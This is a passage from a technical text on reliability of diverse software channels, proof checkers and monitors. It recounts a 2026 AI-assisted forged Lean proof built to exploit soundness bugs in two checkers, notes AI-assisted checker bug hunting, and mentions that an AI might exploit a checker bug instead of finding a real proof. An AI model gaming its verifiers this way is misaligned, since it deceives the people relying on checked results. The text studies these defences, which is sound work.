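Suppose 1 percent of demands are hard. Each version fails on a tenth of the hard demands and never on the rest, so it fails on 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 of all demands, or once in 1,000. If two such versions failed independently, they would fail together once in a million demands. But when the first version fails, the demand must be a hard one, and the second version then has a 1 in 10 chance of failing too. The chance that both fail is therefore:

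0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

Suppose 1% of demands are hard. Each version fails on a hard demand with probability 0.1, independently of the others, and never fails on the rest. A single version then fails once in 1,000 demands. Two versions fail together once in 10,000 demands, a hundred times more often than if their failures were independent across all demands. With three versions and a two-out-of-three vote, the chance of a majority failing on a hard demand is 0.028, so the system fails about once in 3,600 demands, only 3.6 times less often than a single version.

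In general, let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on demand x. Two versions developed separately then fail together with probability:

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

E is the average over all demands, and Var is the variance, which measures how much difficulty varies between demands. The first term is the result if the versions fail independently. The second term is zero only if every demand is equally hard, so the total is almost certain to be higher than the first term alone.

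Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller found a way around this in 1989. If the teams use different methods, different demands may be hard for each version. In the example, suppose 1 percent of demands are still hard for each version, but the two sets are unrelated. Then only 1 demand in 10,000 is hard for both, and the chance that both fail falls back to 1 in a million. If the two sets don't overlap, the versions never fail together. The aim should therefore be to make different demands hard for each team, which keeping the teams in separate buildings does not do.

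### A forged proof that passed two checkers

Proof checkers are useful for studying how versions fail, because many programs implement the same rules. Lean can export a proof in a standard format so that a checker other than its own kernel can examine it. *Lean4Lean* (2024), which presents one such checker, argues that testing does little against soundness bugs, because they are rare and usually occur in cases the developer never considered. In a June presentation, Lean (2026) argued for several independent kernels, because disagreement between them exposes bugs that none would catch alone.

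On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published what looked like a complete disproof of the Collatz conjecture. According to the conjecture, every starting number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. Kumar had produced the disproof with the help of AI, and both Lean's official kernel and nanoda, the main outside checker, accepted it. This is the forged proof mentioned at the start in connection with faults in checkers.

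de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains what went wrong. Lean users can define types of data that contain other structures built from the same type. For example, a tree may hold a list of smaller trees. To handle such a nested type, the kernel generated an auxiliary type and checked that. But if the surrounding structure had a parameter that none of its fields used, the parameter disappeared from the auxiliary type, and the kernel never checked what the user had put there. An invalid expression in that position was enough to prove a contradiction, from which any statement follows. Lean's ordinary front end would have caught it. The forger had to use a program that sent the definition directly to the kernel.

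Nanoda did check that position, but the version that accepted the proof was a week old and had a different bug. It did not check the type name in a projection, an expression that extracts one field from a structure. The forged proof put an expression that this version wrongly accepted in the position that the kernel did not check. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug separately, and nanoda's developer had fixed it a week before anyone reported the kernel bug. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI had seen Chen's report.

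A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel, because its handling of these types was a translation of the kernel's code. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* describes it as "not really an independent implementation". The developers of lean4lean were proving it correct, but the consistency proof did not yet cover these types. According to de Moura, they would have found the bug when they tried to finish that part of the proof.

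The two bugs were unrelated, so an ordinary proof would almost never have triggered both. That reasoning fails when someone can choose the input. Anyone who knows of a bug in each checker can try to build a single proof that triggers them all, and an AI can search for the bugs as well as the proof. Three checkers with one rare bug each therefore protect well against accidents but much less well against a determined attacker.

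Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it on 28 July. The Lean team had a fix ready an hour later. In a release note the same day, the team urged anyone who checks proofs from untrusted sources to update nanoda too.

Lawrence Paulson, one of the creators of Isabelle, wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had detected a soundness error that a kernel had missed. He compared using such checkers to towing a spare car that then breaks down as well. In his view, storing whole proofs for outside checkers is a burden, and Lean puts too much into its kernel because of it.

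Outside checkers did better on the next bugs. Daniel Selsam at OpenAI found them by searching Lean's kernel with an AI specialised in cybersecurity. Lean's notes for the August release show that not all of them were dangerous. Of the six fixes that followed, three repaired soundness bugs, one repaired a possible soundness bug, and two repaired other problems. de Moura reports that nanoda caught all of the bugs, which is good evidence that its faults mostly differ from the kernel's. It doesn't quite answer Paulson, because researchers went looking for these bugs, and catching them did not stop a false proof that anyone was relying on.

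### What the Lean developers changed

At first the developers added tests for the exploit, made the kernel check more of its own assumptions, and set their public checking service to run an up-to-date nanoda by default. In October, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) announced a command that exports a project's proofs and rechecks them in a sandbox, separate from the program that produced them. This separation matters because some attacks work only if they run in the same process as the kernel. On 22 July the developers had fixed a bug that allowed such an attack, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol.

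With the option "paranoid", the command also runs four other checkers and a copy of the official kernel that stops if it detects corrupted memory:

| Checker | How it differs from the official kernel | What it still shares |
|---|---|---|
| nanoda | Separate program in Rust | Lean's rules |
| lean4lean | Written in Lean | Much of the kernel's design |
| con-leche | Written in Lean and proved consistent | Lean's compiler and runtime |
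| con-ron | Rust version of con-leche, proved to follow the same method | con-leche's method |

Claude wrote con-leche and its proof under the supervision of Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so it can never accept a contradiction, provided set theory is consistent. The official kernel checked this proof. The remaining risk is mostly in the compiler and runtime, where fuzzing found lean-zip's memory fault. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust. The two checkers deliberately share one proved method and differ only in their compiler and runtime, because a bug in Lean's runtime is very unlikely to exist in Rust's as well.

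Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers. An AI might exploit such a bug instead of finding a real proof, but Breitner has not seen one try this in Lean without being asked to. Breitner considers proving checkers correct the real solution.

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, as 17 million lines of Lean. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several third-party checkers written in different programming languages were all run on it. The nanoda checker took under 28 minutes, according to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Such repetition may not stay practical, as de Moura warns that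 the present approach does not scale to the largest planned libraries, which could exceed a billion lines.

Running more proof checkers cannot reveal that a theorem states the wrong thing. The Lean community therefore also used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem matched the expert-reviewed statement in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library.

Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, shows what can happen when nobody reviews the statement being proved. Goldbach's conjecture, in one form, is that every even number from 6 up is the sum of two odd primes. Karazoupis wrote a version that replaced the exact equation with a subtraction. Lean's subtraction of natural numbers gives 0 when the true answer is negative, so 3 + 3 − 20 counts as 0 and the primes 3 and 3 appear to add up to 20. All six kernel checks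 correctly accepted the proof, because the theorem as written is true. Among the 999,998 even numbers tested, the pair was a real solution only for 6.

### Versions written by AI

AI has made extra versions cheap. A team that cannot afford three groups of programmers can have three language models each write a program, or use a second model to judge the first one's work. However, the models were trained on much the same text and code, so there is good reason to doubt that they make their mistakes on different demands.

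Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues measured how often language models make the same mistakes in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which covers more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. On a question with four options, models that picked at random among the wrong answers would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

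This is a particular problem for voting, because a voter easily rejects scattered errors but accepts matching ones. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Shashwat Goel, Joschka Strüber and colleagues found a similar pattern in AI models, whose mistakes became more alike as their abilities grew. Models acting as judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy. A second model reviewing a program may therefore overlook the mistakes it would have made itself.

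Fernando Vallecillos-Ruiz, Max Hort and Leon Moonen compared ten models from five families in *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair* (2025). Because the models complemented each other, a perfect selector that picked a correct program whenever any model had written one would have solved up to 83 percent more tasks than the best single model. Choosing the most common answer did much worse because it selected common mistakes. A selection method that favoured diverse answers achieved up to 95 percent of the perfect selector's gain.

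These results concern test questions and programming exercises, and the models have since improved. The results don't measure how often two AI-written shutdown programs would fail together. They still suggest that using a different company's model is a weak form of diversity, and that several AI-written versions are more useful for differential testing before installation than for voting afterwards.

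### Choosing the differences

Since every form of diversity leaves something in common, engineers should start from the faults they fear and make the channels differ there:

| What differs | Example | What the channels still share |
|---|---|---|
| Only the physical parts | Ariane 501's two reference units | The whole design |
| Processor and compiler | Boeing 777 flight computers, which run the same source code on three kinds of processor | Source code and requirements |
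| Program | Knight and Leveson's 27 versions | Specification and hard demands |
| Processor, program and manufacturer | The A320's two types of elevator computer | Overall requirements for the aircraft |
| Measured quantity and principle | A software shutdown on temperature and a mechanical relief valve on pressure | The list of accidents that the designers considered |

The option in the last row usually gives the plant the most protection. A relief valve has no software and doesn't depend on a temperature reading or on L, so a wrong limit, a stuck sensor or a compiler error doesn't affect it. Similarly, the Sizewell B reactor has a second protection system that uses magnetic logic instead of software, in addition to the computer system described earlier. A team may also make one channel simple enough to prove correct and leave the other unproved, which changes how they can calculate the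 combined risk.

Next, the engineers should trace each channel backwards to find what the channels share. This may be a power supply, a clock, a settings file, a library for converting readings, or a requirement that the same colleague helped both teams interpret. They can then test the shared items by making them fail on purpose. If they feed every channel a missing reading, a frozen reading and a value too large for its variable, and all the channels stop, they have found in testing the kind of shared fault that destroyed the first Ariane 5.

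The number of channels can also be misleading. In February 2026, Breitner (2026) counted five checkers in the Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that runs them all on the same tests. By December there were 36, but some share a method or most of their code. For example, Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* describes sonanoda as a modified copy of nanoda.

The late 2026 results from Lean Kernel Arena can also be used to measure how often different checkers fail together. They cover 97 invalid proofs that every checker should reject. Of the 36 checkers, 27 accepted none of these proofs. The other nine made 29 wrong acceptances between them, and 16 of those involved the same five proofs, all about nested types. Six checkers accepted the same one of these five.

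If each checker's errors had fallen at random among the proofs, about 4 pairs of checkers would have been wrong about the same proof. The results contain 29 such pairs, 6 of which involve checkers with related names. The developers chose many of these proofs because some checker had got them wrong before, so the rates don't apply to ordinary proofs. But the results fit Eckhardt and Lee's account well, with nested types as the hard demands.

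The plant's engineers can build a similar collection. Whenever one version fails a test, they should run the same input on every other version and keep it for testing later versions. If the first version has failed on 20 inputs and the second also fails on 5 of them, the second fails in roughly 1 in 4 of the cases where the first does, whatever their separate failure rates. If the first version fails once in 1,000 demands, both would fail together about once in 4,000. To support a stronger claim, the engineers can run the two versions together on random demands and apply the earlier test-count formula to joint failures. Claiming a joint failure rate of at most 1 in a million with 95 percent confidence takes about 3 million demands without a joint failure.

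Repairing the versions while comparing them requires care. Comparison misses the faults they share, so repairs gradually remove the other faults and leave the shared ones behind. After a year of repairs, the two programs may agree on every test because both are right or because both contain the same mistake. An independent measurement, such as a reading from a thermometer or fuel meter, is needed to tell which.

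## Combining proof, tests and backups in one safety claim

Because separately written programs tend to fail on the same demands, engineers cannot multiply their failure probabilities to get a figure for the whole system. But they can do something similar if one channel is so simple that it may contain no critical faults. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) shows how to combine test results for a complex channel with a proof of a simple one.

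### The two channels at Sizewell B

The idea came out of the safety assessment of the Sizewell B reactor in the early 1990s. The reactor has two protection systems, and either can shut it down alone. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software, partly because it also tests its own hardware and manages its spare components. Nobody could plausibly claim that so much code was fault-free, so the requirement was at most 1 failure per 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and does far less. Its design may well have no faults, although a regulator probably wouldn't accept this as certain.

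Let A be the complex channel and B the simple one. Littlewood and Rushby describe each with a different probability:

- p_A = A's probability of failure on demand
- p_B = B's probability of imperfection, the chance that it contains any fault that could ever cause a critical failure

B already exists and either has such a fault or doesn't, so Littlewood and Rushby define its probability of imperfection by imagining all the programs that similar teams might have written for the same job using the same methods. The probability is the chance that a program picked from this collection is imperfect.

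### Why these probabilities can be multiplied

On any demand there are four possibilities:

| | B is perfect | B is imperfect |
|---|---|---|
| A works | Safe shutdown | Safe shutdown |
| A fails | Safe shutdown, because B works | Possibly no shutdown |

The system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst about this case, which is that an imperfect B fails every time A does. This gives:

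P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = p_A × p_B

The last step requires the two events to be independent. If A fails, the demand is probably a hard one, so a second ordinary program is more likely to fail on it too. But A's failure doesn't change the chance that B contains a fault somewhere, because any faults in B were there before the demand arrived and don't depend on which demand it was.

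Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand…*, compare this to drawing a ball from each of two urns. One urn holds every possible demand, and the black balls are the demands on which A fails. The other holds every program that a team might have written for B, and the black balls are the faulty programs. The two draws are independent.

If p_A is 1 in 1,000 and p_B is 1 in 100, the pair fails on at most 1 demand in 100,000. In the earlier example of hard demands, two ordinary programs failed together ten times as often.

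Replacing "B is imperfect" with "B has no valid proof" would break the argument, because a program with a valid proof can still fail if its specification is wrong. The argument also assumes that the system has little in it besides the two channels. A voter or a shared valve needs its own failure probability, as does hardware that wears out, which Littlewood and Rushby leave out for simplicity.

Some assessors still multiply the failure probabilities of two ordinary channels. They first make each figure pessimistic and hope that the pessimism outweighs any dependence between the channels. Zhao and colleagues object that nobody knows how to compare the pessimism with the dependence, so nobody can tell whether the figures are pessimistic enough.

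### Common causes

An assessor has to estimate p_A and p_B, and the estimates may be linked. Suppose the assessor thinks it equally likely that the developers understood the plant well or badly. If they understood it well, p_A is 0.0002 and p_B is 0.002. If they understood it badly, both are nine times larger. The averages are 0.001 and 0.01, and their product is 10 in a million. But the average of the two possible products is 16.4 in a million, so multiplying the averages is too optimistic.

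Littlewood and Rushby argue that the only sound reason for such a link is something that could be wrong with both channels, such as a misunderstood requirement or a shared sensor. They give this a probability C and assume that, if it is the case, the system fails on every demand. Let P_A and P_B be the assessor's average estimates of p_A and p_B when there is no common fault. The chance that the system fails on the next demand is then at most:

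C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B

For their example they take C = 10⁻⁵, which was the lowest figure that guidance for British nuclear plants then recommended for common-cause faults. With P_A = 10⁻³ and P_B = 10⁻², the bound is about 2 × 10⁻⁵, or 1 failure in 50,000 demands. The table shows what happens when the figures change:

| C | P_A | P_B | System fails at most once in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻³ | 1 (no confidence in B) | 990 demands |
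| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻² | 50,000 demands |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 91,000 demands |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻³ | 0 (B certainly perfect) | 100,000 demands |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻² | 91,000 demands |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 500,000 demands |

If the simple channel, B, is 99 percent likely to be perfect, the bound on the system's risk is about fifty times lower than with no confidence in B. After that, a better proof gains very little. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* works through the third row, where B is ten times less likely to be imperfect, and the bound falls by less than half. Once P_B is below C divided by P_A, here 1 in 100, common causes account for most of the remaining risk, and the engineers should work on those.

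Littlewood and Rushby think a C of 10⁻⁷ could be plausible for two channels with almost nothing in common, but they prefer 10⁻⁵ because C also has to cover any remaining link between the assessor's two estimates.

### A requirement that both channels get wrong

Suppose the vessel is dangerous above 180 degrees, but the requirements give the limit as 200. Channel A passes all its tests because the oracle also uses 200. Channel B has a valid proof. Both shut the plant down too late, and only C allows for this.

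This is a serious weakness, because wrong requirements are common. In *Software Verification and System Assurance*, Rushby (2009) writes that they appear to be the main source of failure in safety-critical systems, and they were the largest category in the British study of 34 incidents. Taken literally, a C of 10⁻⁵ means 99.999 percent confidence that the channels have no fault in common. Testing could support such a figure only with about 300,000 failure-free demands and an oracle that doesn't come from the same requirements.

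An assessor might do better to estimate how much harm a shared fault would cause. A 1 percent chance of a shared fault that affects 1 demand in 1,000 also contributes 10⁻⁵ to the risk. Both figures need evidence too, but people can at least argue about them sensibly.

Shared parts are easier to find than shared misunderstandings. In October 2008, an Airbus A330 had an accident near Learmonth, Australia, because its software used a poor method to remove spikes from data on the angle between the wings and the airflow. Littlewood and Rushby point out that this software had no separately designed backup. Software that processes sensor data can therefore be a single point of failure even when the rest of a system is diverse.

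At the plant, if both channels share a sensor that is broken on 1 demand in 1,000, C is at least 10⁻³, and the proof of channel B makes almost no difference to the total. Giving each channel its own sensor removes most of this risk. Having B measure pressure instead of temperature would also protect against a wrong temperature limit.

### Multiplying the claims and adding the doubts

Engineers can also avoid estimating C by stating how confident they are in each channel's figure. They then apply a rule that Littlewood and Rushby summarise as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". Suppose an assessor is 95 percent confident that p_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90 percent confident that p_B is below 10⁻⁴. The system's failure probability can exceed 10⁻⁸ only if at least one of these claims is wrong. The chance of that is at most 5 + 10 = 15 percent, however the two doubts are related. The assessor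 can therefore be at least 85 percent confident that the system fails less than once in 100 million demands.

The result is weaker than it sounds because it doesn't limit how bad the system could be in the other 15 percent of cases. *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) describes an assessor who is 95 percent confident that p_A is below 10⁻⁵ and 95 percent confident that p_B is below 10⁻². By the rule, this assessor is 90 percent confident that the system fails less than once in 10 million demands. But the two 5 percent doubts might concern the same situation, in which both channels are certain to fail. The chance of failure on the next demand would then be about 1 in 20.

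The assessor can improve on this by ruling out the extremes. If p_A is certainly no more than 10⁻³ and p_B certainly no more than 0.1, the worst case is a 5 percent chance that both are at these limits. That contributes 0.05 × 10⁻³ × 0.1, and the total comes to about 1 in 200,000. (The paper prints 1 in 100,000, apparently because of an arithmetic slip.)

Littlewood and Povyakalo also rigorously justify the informal habit of multiplying pessimistic figures for this kind of system. If the assessor raises the average estimates of p_A and p_B by one standard deviation each, the product is a safe bound however p_A and p_B are related.

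### Where a figure for imperfection could come from

The argument so far depends on P_B, which nobody can measure by running the program. Rushby suggests dividing it among the ways a proof can mislead. The largest concern is that someone formalised the requirements or assumptions wrongly. The second is incompleteness, such as a gap between the model in the proof and the code on the machine, and the smallest is an unsound proof checker. For a total of 1 in 10,000, Rushby would allow 1 in 100,000 for the checker and split the rest between the other two.

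Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, do the same for programs that must meet deadlines, as the shutdown program must. A proof that a program always finishes in time can be wrong because of the hardware model, the theory, the analysis tool or the people using it. In one of their real examples, the processor's handbook listed the wrong delay for an instruction. In another, researchers published a proved method in 1994 for analysing messages on CAN, a network used in cars. Manufacturers used it on at least 20 million cars before anyone noticed, in 2007, that it could give unsafe answers.

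In both cases, engineers could show that no deadline would have been missed, because the analysis left plenty of spare time. A flaw in a proof therefore doesn't always make the program imperfect. Burns and Littlewood conclude that a simple program with good tools and large time margins could have a P_B below 1 in 1,000, and perhaps below 1 in 10,000.

These probabilities are expert judgements, and there is little evidence for the smaller ones. Under Littlewood and Strigini's rule for a method that has always succeeded, an observer with no prior opinion needs 98 successes to put the chance that the next attempt fails at 1 in 100, and 9,998 to put it at 1 in 10,000. Nobody has a record of 9,998 proved programs known to be free of critical faults. Rushby's 1 in 100,000 for the checker also looks optimistic if an AI wrote the proof and only one checker accepted it. For a very small program, 1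 in 100 seems defensible if several people have looked hard for errors in its specification and assumptions. Littlewood and Rushby use this figure in their example because, they say, nobody has experience of assessing such probabilities.

Better figures might come from the operating record of earlier systems that the same developers built in the same way. *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2018) develops a method for using such records.

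### A channel that is only nearly perfect

A program with one fault that matters once in a billion demands is imperfect, but in practice it is as good as a perfect one. Zhao and colleagues therefore call B "quasi-perfect" if its probability of failure on demand is at most some small number ε. If p_B is now the probability that B is worse than this, the bound becomes:

P(system fails) ≤ ε × (1 − p_B) + p_A × p_B

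The first term covers the case where B is quasi-perfect, meaning that it fails on at most a fraction ε of demands. This term isn't multiplied by p_A because B's rare failures might all occur on demands where A fails too.

Zhao and colleagues suggest choosing ε from the system's expected life. A reactor with two demands a year for 50 years has 100 demands, so an ε of 10⁻⁴ gives about a 99 percent chance that B never fails. This may be enough for B alone, but it is too lax for the combined claim. With p_A = 10⁻³ and p_B = 10⁻², it gives a bound of about 1 in 9,000, compared with 1 in 100,000 if B is treated as simply perfect or imperfect. An ε of 10⁻⁶ lowers the bound to about 1 in 91,000.

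The advantage of quasi-perfection is that tests can support it. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with figures loosely based on Knight and Leveson's experiment, in which 6 of the 27 programs never failed:

| Clean tests of B | Bound on the chance that B is imperfect | Bound on the chance that B fails more than once in a million demands |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 76% | 76% |
| 100,000 | 76% | 74% |
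| 10 million | 76% | 0.014% |

The middle column stops improving because testing can't distinguish a perfect program from one that almost never fails. The last column improves sharply after about a million tests. A simulator running one demand a second would finish ten million in 116 days, which is practical for a small program that rarely changes.

A reviewer of the paper doubted that any of this would help in practice. The reviewer argued that assessors who won't commit to a complete set of beliefs will hardly be more willing to state a few percentages when a mistake could have legal consequences. Zhao and colleagues reply that a useful claim needs at least a few percentages, and that an assessor who cannot give them should decline to make a claim.

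### Two shutdown channels at the plant

The proved shutdown program is channel B. The plant also has channel A, a larger program that compares several sensors, detects frozen readings and predicts the temperature a minute ahead. Each channel has its own sensors, computer and valve. The target is still at most one failed shutdown in a billion hours, which allows 1 failure in 11,400 demands.

Suppose A has passed 3,000 random demands, so the assessor uses P_A = 1 in 1,000. The assessor is 90 percent sure that B is perfect, so P_B is 0.1. With C = 10⁻⁵, the bound is 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, or about 1 in 9,100, which just misses the target. The engineers could reach it by becoming 92.3 percent sure that B is perfect, but it is probably easier to run another 3,000 demands on A, which takes less than an hour on the simulator. If A passes these too, P_A falls to 1 in 2,000 and the bound to 6 × 10⁻⁵, or about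 1 in 16,700.

Tests of B can also help. The earlier calculation gave a failure probability of at most 1 in 76,000 for a program that is 90 percent likely to be perfect and has passed 3,000 random demands. Two channels can't do worse than B alone, so this bound also applies to the pair. It is better than the product, which takes no account of how an imperfect B performed in tests. Channel A is still worth having because, if B has a serious fault that the tests missed, A gives the plant another way to shut down. A should work on at least 1,999 demands in 2,000, as long as the same misunderstanding did not affect it.

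Letting either channel stop the plant also adds needless shutdowns. With one demand every ten years and the earlier figure of $50 million per accident, accidents cost an average of about $2,500 a year with channel A alone. Adding B cuts this to $300. But if there is a 10 percent chance that B has a fault that causes one needless shutdown a year, at the earlier figure of $50,000 each, B also adds an average of $5,000 a year in shutdown costs, more than it saves.

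An accident can also kill people, so the plant might install B anyway. Still, the engineers should prove that B never shuts the plant down without a reason, as the second formula of the improved specification requires. If the proof reduces the 10 percent to 1 percent, needless shutdowns by B cost only $500 a year.

### Monitors and false alarms

A monitor watches a channel that is working all the time, so there are no separate demands to count. Littlewood and Rushby instead use F_A, the rate at which the main channel fails dangerously. If P_B is the probability that the monitor is imperfect at detecting such failures, then:

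rate of missed failures ≤ M + F_A × P_B

M is the rate of missed failures caused by parts that the monitor and the main channel share, such as sensors. It plays much the same role as C, but Littlewood and Rushby expect good design to make it much smaller. The main channel follows detailed operating requirements, while the monitor checks a simple safety property, so they see little reason why doubts about one should affect an assessor's confidence in the other.

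Suppose the burner planner would overheat the vessel once in 1,000 hours, the monitor has a P_B of 1 in 100, and M is 10⁻⁷ per hour. The monitor then misses about 1.01 × 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour, or one every 11 years. Each miss places a demand on the shutdown system, which fails at most 6 times in 100,000 demands. Multiplying the miss rate by this failure probability gives about one accident in 1.6 billion hours.

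This multiplication is valid only if the shutdown channels don't share sensors with the monitor and were tested in situations like the ones the monitor misses. Those situations may be unusual. For example, if the monitor handles every slow rise in temperature, most of the remaining demands could be sudden jumps.

False alarms need their own calculation:

rate of false alarms ≤ M′ + F′ × P′_B

Here M′ is the rate of false alarms caused by shared parts, P′_B is the probability that the monitor has a fault that could cause false alarms, and F′ is how often a monitor with such a fault would raise them. The main channel's reliability doesn't appear because the main channel can't prevent a false alarm. Littlewood and Rushby think a P_B of 1 in 1,000 would make missed failures much rarer, but that P′_B may have to be as low as 1 in a million if a false alarm is dangerous. Failure-free tests of the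 monitor can relax this requirement by showing that F′ is small.

Even a proof that the monitor was perfect would not have prevented the false alarm on Flight 903, because the monitor worked as its designers intended and the fault was in the property it checked. How well a property indicates danger varies between situations, so Littlewood and Rushby treat it as a separate question of reliability that P_B does not cover.

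### Recording the argument in an assurance case

With so many figures and conditions, engineers need a written record of why they believe the total. Rushby (2007), in *Just-in-Time Certification*, describes the approval of a critical system as a judgement that rests on claims, evidence and an argument connecting them. Under many standards, developers follow prescribed steps and produce prescribed evidence, while most of the claims and the argument remain unstated. In an assurance case, they write all three down so that a regulator can challenge each step. For the plant's two channels, it might include:

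| Claim | Evidence | What would reopen the question |
|---|---|---|
| Either channel can cut off the fuel alone | Tests with the other channel disconnected | A change to the valves or wiring |
| Common causes defeat both channels on at most 1 demand in 100,000 | Separate sensors, a search for shared parts, and an outside review of the temperature limit | A newly discovered danger |
| A fails on at most 1 demand in 2,000 | 6,000 random demands without a failure | A new version of A |
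| B is perfect with 90 percent probability | The proof, the list of assumptions and the checks on the specification | Any critical failure of B, or a broken assumption |
| The system fails on at most 1 demand in 16,700 | Littlewood and Rushby's formula applied to the claims above | A change to any of them |

The last column matters because the claims depend on different things. One failure of A changes an estimate, but one critical failure of B during final testing shows that B is not perfect. Littlewood and Rushby say that B must then be replaced entirely. The table also shows that the second claim has the weakest support.

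Rushby complains that standards often ask for several kinds of evidence on the unstated principle that more is better. Two kinds of evidence may miss the same fault, just as two programs may contain the same fault. Proofs of two separate properties are easier to combine, because if both proofs are valid, the program has both properties. Tests can then be used mainly to check the assumptions behind the proofs.

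### What aircraft guidelines allow

Aviation guidelines already let developers exchange rigour in the main channel for rigour in the monitor. DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, sets more objectives for software whose failure would do more harm. Rushby matches its levels with the failure rates that regulators expect:

| Level | Worst result of a failure | Objectives for the developers | Matching failure rate per hour |
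|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: the aircraft cannot continue to fly and land safely | 66 | 10⁻⁹ |
| B | Hazardous | 65 | 10⁻⁷ |
| C | Major | 57 | 10⁻⁵ |

ARP4754, a guideline for complex aircraft systems, suggested in its 1996 edition that a Level C main channel and a Level A monitor could together count as a Level A system. Any mechanism that coordinates them must also be Level A. Developers can then put less effort into the large main channel and concentrate on the small monitor.

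Under the monitor formula, if the main channel fails 10⁻⁵ times an hour and the target is 10⁻⁹, this exchange requires the monitor's probability of imperfection to be below 1 in 10,000 and failures from shared parts to be rarer than one in a billion hours. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that their result could provide a formal basis for such rules. They reported in 2012 that a revision of the guideline was adding ways to calculate other combinations.

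It is doubtful that the levels justify these numbers. Level A has only nine more objectives than Level C, yet the failure rate associated with it is 10,000 times lower. Rushby's 2007 paper also cites an analysis of Level A and Level B aircraft software that found significant numbers of anomalies in both, with no noticeable difference in rate. The figure of 1 in 10,000 is probably better justified for a small monitor with a proof than for one that has only met the Level A objectives, though the evidence for it is weak in either case.

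The exchange also works only if the aircraft can manage without the main channel. When the monitor raises an alarm, other systems ignore the main channel's output, so the result is no action instead of a wrong one. This is acceptable for one of two autopilots, but a function with no substitute needs a main channel that is good enough on its own.

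## What can be proved before an AI system changes itself

Each claim in the plant's assurance case is about a particular program, and a new version of that program reopens it. Engineers can cope with this because they decide when to install a new version. A self-modifying AI system changes its own code, weights or training, or produces its successor, so the system under assessment may also write the next one. (The weights are the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts.)

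Suppose the burner planner is such a system and rewrites itself every night to increase the plant's production. A proof that Monday's planner never requests full power above 190 degrees does not cover Tuesday's planner, which is a different program. The engineers can repeat the proof for each new version before it runs, or keep the safety functions in a part that the planner cannot change. A more ambitious idea is to let the planner change itself only after it has proved that the change is good.

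### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, worked out this idea in theory. A Gödel machine starts with a problem solver, which deals with the outside world, and a proof searcher, which looks for improvements to the whole program. It may rewrite any part of itself, including the proof searcher, but only after proving this about some moment t:

expected reward if it switches at t > expected reward if it keeps searching at t

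The right-hand side includes any better rewrite that the machine might find later, so the machine will not accept a small improvement if waiting would bring a higher reward. The machine does not always have to calculate the two rewards. If a rewrite would double the speed of a subroutine and takes almost no time to install, it may be easy to prove that switching is better without knowing by how much.

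Such a proof needs axioms about everything that affects the reward:

| Axioms about | On the plant | If they are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The hardware | What each instruction does to memory | The new program does not behave as the proof predicts |
| The starting program | The planner's own code | The proof is about some other program |
| The environment | The vessel heats by at most 2 degrees a second | A "useful" rewrite may overheat the vessel |
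| The goal | Production minus the cost of fuel | The planner may wear out the valve, because wear costs it nothing |

Schmidhuber also assumes that the axioms don't contradict each other. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects to the axioms about the environment. It argues that a machine has to assume some probabilities for what it will observe, and that these are arbitrary, so its proofs about the outside world are no more reliable than statistical estimates. The objection seems right, but it doesn't apply to proofs about the machine's own code.

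Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine must ignore any improvement that it cannot prove useful, either at all or in the time available. The initial searcher tries small proof-writing programs and divides its time among them according to their probability, which falls with their length. If there are 10 possible instructions, a program of 20 instructions gets about 1 part in 10²⁰ of the time. If that program needs 1,000 steps to write the proof, the search could take around 10²³ steps, or three million years at a billion steps a second. Schmidhuber proves that the search is as fast as possible up to a constant factor, but in this example that factor is about 10²⁰. Later systems inspired by the Gödel machine test changes instead of proving them useful.

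### The Löbian obstacle

A system that requires proof has trouble approving a successor that works the same way, even with unlimited time. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) named this problem the Löbian obstacle, after a theorem Martin Löb published in 1955.

Let T be the theory in which the planner reasons, meaning a fixed set of axioms and inference rules. The old planner wants to install a new one and reasons as follows:

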